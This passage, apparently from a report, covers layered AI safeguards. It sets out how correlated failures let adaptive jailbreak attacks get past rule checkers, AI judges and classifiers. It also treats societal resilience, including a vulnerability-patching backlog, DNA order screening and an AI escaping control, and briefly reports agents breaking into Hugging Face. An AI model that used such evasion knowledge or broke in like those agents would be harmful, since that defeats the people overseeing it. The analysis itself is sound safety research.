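The good result for rules has limits. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions on the part of the test set that covered cloud services and other subjects they weren't written for. On a set of risky code from another team, the overlap between the rules' and judges' failures was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. The rules and judges also didn't pass Yang's formal test for independence, so the study detected no dependence between them but didn't establish that they were independent. Nobody in the study was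 trying to get past the checkers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did include an attacker who adapts. They put seven safeguards around an older open-weight model, Vicuna-7B. For two safeguards that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, they give the joint miss rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

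where ρ is the correlation between the failures. By this formula, any two safeguards in the worked example above have a correlation of only about 0.18, while the two AI judges in the table have one of about 0.43. The example is therefore mild by comparison.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards separately, most pairs of safeguards failed on many of the same harmful requests, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the overlap apparently came from the model itself, because attacks succeed more easily on some requests than on others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation. A developer with this problem might gain more by strengthening the model against the requests where attacks succeed easily than by adding a safeguard that works differently.

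They also attacked the safeguards in combination, which matters more to someone running a product. A combination of six that left out the strongest safeguard let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone and the 47% suggested by the separate tests. Four pairs tested the same way did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair.

The full set of seven safeguards let through only 2%, but the strongest one, a model that classifies requests and answers, let through 3% by itself. A different kind of automated attacker got past that safeguard 19% of the time with far fewer attempts. The full set also refused 83% of harmless requests in one test, compared with 8% for the model alone. These numbers probably don't carry over to current products, but they are a good reason to test a combination as a whole, including its effect on honest users.

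### Leveson's criticism of the Swiss cheese model

These results seem to strengthen Nancy Leveson's complaint that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. Her more basic objection, in *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), is that accidents happen when assumptions about a system or its surroundings turn out to be false. Engineers use the same assumptions in their tests and simulations, so testing may only make them more confident, as it could have done with the CoinRun agent.

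Leveson gives the example of her husband, who always fills the car's tank before he comes home, so she never checks it. One day he forgets, and she is stranded. One safeguard had worked so well that she stopped using the other. A company could make the same mistake if it stopped reading the alerts from its monitors because its content filter caught nearly everything.

Leveson also separates safety from reliability. A gun that always fires is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but it is far more dangerous in the mall. In *Safety-III* (2026), she claims that most major accidents occur while the system is operating very reliably, and she attributes them to inadequate control over hazards rather than a chain of failures. Phishing fits this account well, since the model that writes the email may be working as intended.

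In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) defends Reason against Leveson's claim that Reason had merely reinvented an older picture of accidents as a row of falling dominoes. A falling domino knocks over the next, but in Reason's model the next barrier normally holds when the first one fails. Hopkins adds that Reason did consider the wider system, since he traced such failures to managers' decisions.

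Hopkins is right about the dominoes. But he concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest. He doesn't blame the model for this. That is fair to Reason, but a developer who multiplies the layers' miss rates can still underestimate how often they all fail together.

Layers don't have to be fully independent to be useful. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second safeguard reduces the risk whenever it stops something the first one misses. The two AI judges miss many of the same cases, yet adding the second still cut the misses from 10.5% to 5.2%. In the worked example, three safeguards with a common weakness let through 2.05%, compared with 10% for one. These reductions are worthwhile, provided nobody assumes the rates are as low as the 1.1% and 0.1% that independence would give. The benefit also disappears if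 the company uses the extra layer to justify giving an agent more dangerous permissions.

### A map with assumptions

The stages at which two safeguards act aren't enough to tell whether they share a weakness. The rules and the AI judges missed mostly different cases, even though they check the same action at the same moment and a map by stage would put them in one cell. If a developer used one AI model to filter the training data, grade answers in post-training and monitor the finished product, those safeguards would fill three cells but share that model's weaknesses.

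In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related case in world models, which predict what would happen if a robot or other agent took some action. Their six-stage map separates predicting the results from evaluating them, but they warn that one network may do both, and that the shared data and internal representations can then make both fail together.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes separating safeguards by mechanism, model and organization. These distinctions are a better guide than lifecycle stage to whether safeguards will fail together, although the results with the DeepSeek judge suggest that changing the model alone isn't enough. A map could help by recording the assumptions behind each safeguard, as in this sketch for an AI agent that handles office work.

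| Stage | Safeguard | Assumption | What else depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Filter for dangerous text | The developer's definition of "dangerous" covers the real risks | Capability tests based on the same definition |
| Post-training | AI feedback | The grading model recognizes bad behavior | The AI monitor, if it comes from a similar model |
| Testing | Capability tests | The model shows its full ability | The strength of the sandbox; the safety case |
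| Use | Fixed rules for actions | A forbidden action has recognizable wording | Nothing else in this table |
| Use | AI monitor | The monitoring model understands what the agent is doing | AI feedback, if it uses a similar model |
| Use | Human review of alerts | The reviewer has time and receives an accurate record | Every monitor that sends its alerts to that person |

Judging by the columns beyond the first two, a funder would probably do better to pay for safeguards such as more rules, a second reviewer, or a capability test by people who define the danger differently than for a second AI monitor. A funder who read only the first two columns might choose the monitor, because an agent does its damage at the "use" stage.

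Testers can also make one of these assumptions false on purpose, for instance by giving the agent a harmful task that the grading model is known to misjudge, and then count how many safeguards fail. Repeating this test for each row would replace some of the guesses in the last column with measurements.

No developer can list every assumption, and if Leveson is right, the dangerous ones are often those nobody noticed until an accident. It would still make sense to put at least one safeguard outside the developer's control, where other people have made different assumptions.

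## Societal resilience as the outermost layer

Some defenses work no matter which AI model causes the trouble or who made it. Banks can check unusual payments, hospitals can keep backup generators, and governments can stockpile vaccines. Researchers call this outermost layer societal resilience, and the scientists who met in Singapore made it a separate research area in 2026. It depends on how quickly thousands of other organizations can act, rather than on a developer's assumptions about its own model.

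### From development to harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the route to harm into five steps: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and the harm has a wider impact. Most AI safety methods act on the first two steps, for example by training a model to refuse requests or limiting who can use it. The paper uses "adaptation" for measures that act later, which reduce the expected damage while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread.

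People can adapt by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the impact. In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses a language model to write spear phishing messages (phishing aimed at particular people) to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

| Step | What happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing emails | Training the model to refuse suspicious requests |
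| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Closing the accounts of customers who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal writes personalized emails to employees | Avoid: keep staff names and contact details private; threaten punishment |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal gets secret files | Defend: train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
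| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: keep false documents among the real ones; discourage the company's engineers from working for that state |

The measures in the last three rows would work just as well against emails written by a person. Their timing is more complicated than the table shows. The company has to plant the false documents long before the theft they are meant to remedy, and courts punish criminals after a crime, although the threat of punishment is a deterrent beforehand.

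Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle of adaptation in which society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses and implements responses, measures the results and starts again. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. The cycle can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and harm is often harder to trace to an AI system than disease is to cigarettes.

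The main argument for adaptation is that any given capability gets cheaper over time. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computation than GPT-3. A government can supervise a few large developers, but supervising everyone who could afford last year's technology would be impractical and intrusive.

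### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by what they do about a shock. Resistance makes the shock less likely or less severe, absorption keeps essential services running during it, recovery restores normal service afterward, and adaptation makes the next shock less damaging. These are some of their examples:

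| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Find and patch flaws; require a second proof of identity at login |
| Absorb | Detect outbreaks early, trace contacts, quarantine | Isolate infected machines while backup systems take over |
| Recover | Distribute stockpiled vaccines and equipment | Restore data from copies kept offline |
| Adapt | Strengthen international biosecurity rules | Report incidents and reward better security |

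"Adapt" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier paper by Bernardi and colleagues, whose definition would include nearly everything in the table. A budget for "adaptation" could therefore cover all four rows or only the last one, depending on the definition.

Bengio and colleagues drew these examples from attacks and disasters that didn't involve AI. There is good reason to think offline backups help after a cyberattack, but much less is known about whether they help enough when AI makes attacks more frequent. Resilience in one sector can also depend on another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

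### Finding flaws and fixing them

Cyber defense has the most detailed current numbers. In April 2026, through its Project Glasswing program, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. On 22 May, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than by how fast they could find them.

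Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, the model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 90.6%. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws by then, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

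Patching a software flaw takes a lot of human work. In *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*, Shivam lists the usual steps: reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, agree with the maintainer on when to disclose it, write and test a fix, and distribute it. Patching a serious flaw takes about two weeks on average.

Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study of the patching backlog by the security company Tuskira. Over about nine weeks, Anthropic reported 1,596 verified flaws of all severities, or roughly 25 a day. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, but they made only about 1.5 recorded fixes a day. Businesses must then test each patch before installing it, because a fix can break software that relied on the old behavior. Tuskira estimates that three to five months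 pass between the private report of a flaw and a working fix in a company's systems.

If 90.6% of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated as serious are real, about 5,600 need patching. At 1.5 fixes a day, that would take about ten years.

The gap has since grown. The September and November figures below come from the security company VulnCheck, which tracks Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. The counts in the middle column aren't fully comparable, because the later ones include duplicates and withdrawn reports.

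| 2026 | Flaws found | Reported to maintainers or listed in the ledger | Recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic's models found about 200 flaws a day, while the ledger gained about two fixes a week. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats this as a failure of the program. But dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 findings understates the success rate, because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. In September, VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it.

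Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it partly justified. He points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products don't appear in the ledger. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than all the fixes in the ledger. An organization with its own security engineers can evidently keep up much better than a small project can.

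In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Tuskira and VulnCheck sell security services, so they have an interest in the problem too. Still, according to all of these accounts, including Anthropic's, vulnerabilities are being found faster than they are fixed.

The backlog has caused little recorded harm so far. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. An unpatched flaw becomes more dangerous once attackers can find it with their own models.

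### Screening orders for DNA

A model's advice on making a pathogen is of little use without materials, and laboratories often buy their DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is, and has an expert review anything suspicious. Bengio and colleagues list sequence and customer screening as ways to resist a biological attack, but they don't estimate what share of the world's orders is screened.

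Suppose that companies with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. Screening would then stop 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of attackers who chose a supplier at random, but none of those who knew which suppliers didn't screen. A rule that covers every supplier would stop some of these informed attackers, which better software at the companies that already screen would not do. This is a reason to prefer legal requirements to voluntary screening.

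Full coverage would still leave gaps. An attacker could split a sequence among several suppliers so no single order looks dangerous, as the car thief split his question between two conversations. Software that looks for known sequences may miss an altered one that works the same way. A laboratory with its own machine for making DNA doesn't have to order any. But a rejected DNA order may leave the supplier with a name and a delivery address, whereas someone whose jailbreak fails can often try again without consequence.

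Other biological defenses don't depend on catching the attacker. Protective equipment, disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses would help however someone obtained the pathogen, and in a natural pandemic too, but they take a long time to build up. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

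### The adaptation buffer

Restricting access to the most capable models can give defenders more time. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to proposals to keep such capabilities from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

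Toner distinguishes two policy aims. A government may want to watch the most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford to build. Or it may want to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, out of the wrong hands. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year until it runs on a home computer. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective.

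The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar point from the history of nuclear nonproliferation, which has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement was possible partly because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, and AI has no equally good physical bottleneck once a model's weights are public.

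So Toner would use restrictions to gain time rather than to prevent the spread of a capability altogether. Developers could keep a new model private for a while, and researchers could forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so preparation starts sooner. Governments could use the time to help utilities improve their security or to stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in either field.

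Estimates of the buffer's length vary. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models about one year behind the best closed ones on an index that combines 39 benchmarks, while the 2026 Singapore Consensus gave a range of 3 to 12 months. Tuskira estimated that getting one fix into use takes three to five months, so a company could complete at least two rounds of finding and patching flaws in a 12-month buffer but might not finish one in a 3-month buffer. These averages don't show when any particular skill, such as hacking, will reach open-weight models.

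Toner raises several objections to her own proposal. Multiple threats could arrive at once, infrastructure companies could be very hard to reform, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She claims only that the strategy is a better bet than trying to restrict access forever.

The buffer also protects only against people who have to wait for a public model. It would end early if somebody stole the weights, and it didn't protect Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents that broke in belonged to the developer. Defenders don't all benefit equally, either. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but a small water utility outside the program has to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in its software.

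### A layer with many owners

Resilience research includes measures that have very little in common. The table places five of them on the chain from development to impact.

| Measure | Who has to act | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments | Development: it can reveal a large training run before the model exists |
| Agent identity | Developers of agents, websites | Use: it lets people trace an agent's actions |
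| Content provenance | Model developers, camera makers, social media platforms | Initial harm: it helps people recognize a fake |
| Public literacy | Schools, journalists, governments | Initial harm: it makes people harder to fool |
| Incident reporting | Companies that build or use AI, and a body that collects the reports | After the impact, to help prevent a repetition |

Compute monitoring acts at the beginning of the chain and incident reporting at the end. The main thing these measures have in common is that the developer can't run them alone, but several still need the developer's help. For example, a developer won't report an incident that it hides or doesn't notice. Offline backups and protective equipment depend much less on the developer, so a funder who wants protection against a developer's mistakes would have reason to prefer them.

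Bernardi and colleagues also have trouble keeping the layer separate. They count watermarking as a restriction on diffusion when a developer adds it and as a defense when voters use it to identify a fake video. Their defenses against loss of control include research on making AI systems follow human wishes, which changes the systems themselves and so isn't adaptation by their own definition.

Nobody owns the layer as a whole, which makes it hard to fund. Bengio and colleagues explain that the benefits are spread so widely that each organization has an incentive to spend too little, and that developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their systems cause. Their report gives these figures:

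- Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund of $2 million for societal resilience.
- OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity.
- Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects.
- The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants of up to £200,000 each for safeguarding societal systems, with a total of up to £4 million.

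Together these four commitments come to less than $70 million, or about 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has also pledged $25 billion to several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience. If a tenth of that pledge went to resilience, it would be over 35 times the other four commitments combined. Any estimate of total spending on resilience therefore depends mostly on how the foundation divides its pledge.

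Climate policy offers a rough comparison. According to an estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues, 27% of climate finance goes to adapting to climate change rather than limiting it. The right proportion for AI may be different, but climate funders at least have an estimate of theirs.

Governments could change the incentives by offering tax credits, promising to buy a defensive product once someone develops it, or making companies liable for harm. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more for risky deployments.

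### Harms that society can and can't recover from

Resilience works best against harms that happen often and leave society able to learn from them. In Britain, pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Society can sometimes repair even a serious failure. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could rerun an election if strong evidence showed that AI-generated media had manipulated it, and they note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections.

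Loss of control is a harder case. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual version in which companies, governments and armies hand over more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until people can no longer oversee the results. Governments could avoid this by limiting automation in high-stakes decisions, and defend against it by requiring human review. As a remedy, an agency could remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies, but only while it still has the power to do so. The paper warns that some damage could become permanent if a harmful process continues unchecked even briefly.

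Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the hands of criminals but none with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against a takeover.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls resilience a neglected way to reduce existential risk. To stop an AI system that has escaped control, authorities might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure, which could itself do great harm. If hospitals and water systems could operate without the affected networks, a shutdown would kill fewer people and authorities would be freer to order it.

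This is a good argument for backups, but the paper goes too far when it calls resilience measures "highly tractable". Preparing a whole country to manage without critical infrastructure would be a huge project, and the paper says the public can't tell whether existing plans would cope with such a loss on a national scale. Backups would also help only if a shutdown could still stop the AI system. After an irreversible loss of control, people could no longer recover or adapt, so protection would have to come from resisting the shock and absorbing the disruption caused by containing it.

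### The burden on everyone else

Some people worry that talk of resilience lets AI companies off too lightly. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes their objection that such talk treats the technology as inevitable, passes responsibility to people who had no part in building it, and urges them to adjust. The paper adds that technology companies have used the word "resilience" to promote their charitable projects and to argue against regulation.

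Some of this work has already passed to open-source maintainers. VulnCheck complains that one of Anthropic's scanning tools leaves maintainers to check whether its reports are correct. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports. In Anthropic's defense, attackers would eventually find many of the real flaws anyway. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process the reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026).

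Simons and colleagues reply to the objection by measuring what companies contribute. They adapted a framework for rating countries to rate businesses that deploy AI agents. The ratings cover both the exposure a business creates and the help it offers. A business makes society more vulnerable when many people come to depend on its product, especially in critical infrastructure. It helps people cope by giving them tools to detect failures and support when something goes wrong. It helps society adapt by limiting dangerous uses and publishing what it learns from failures.

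The scheme was tried on Microsoft's public documents. Documents can show that a company offers a monitoring tool, but not whether customers use it or whether it works, so a real assessment would also need evidence from customers. A score also doesn't make anyone pay, but liability or a required contribution to a shared fund could. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, but could still help pay for the defenses those copies make necessary.
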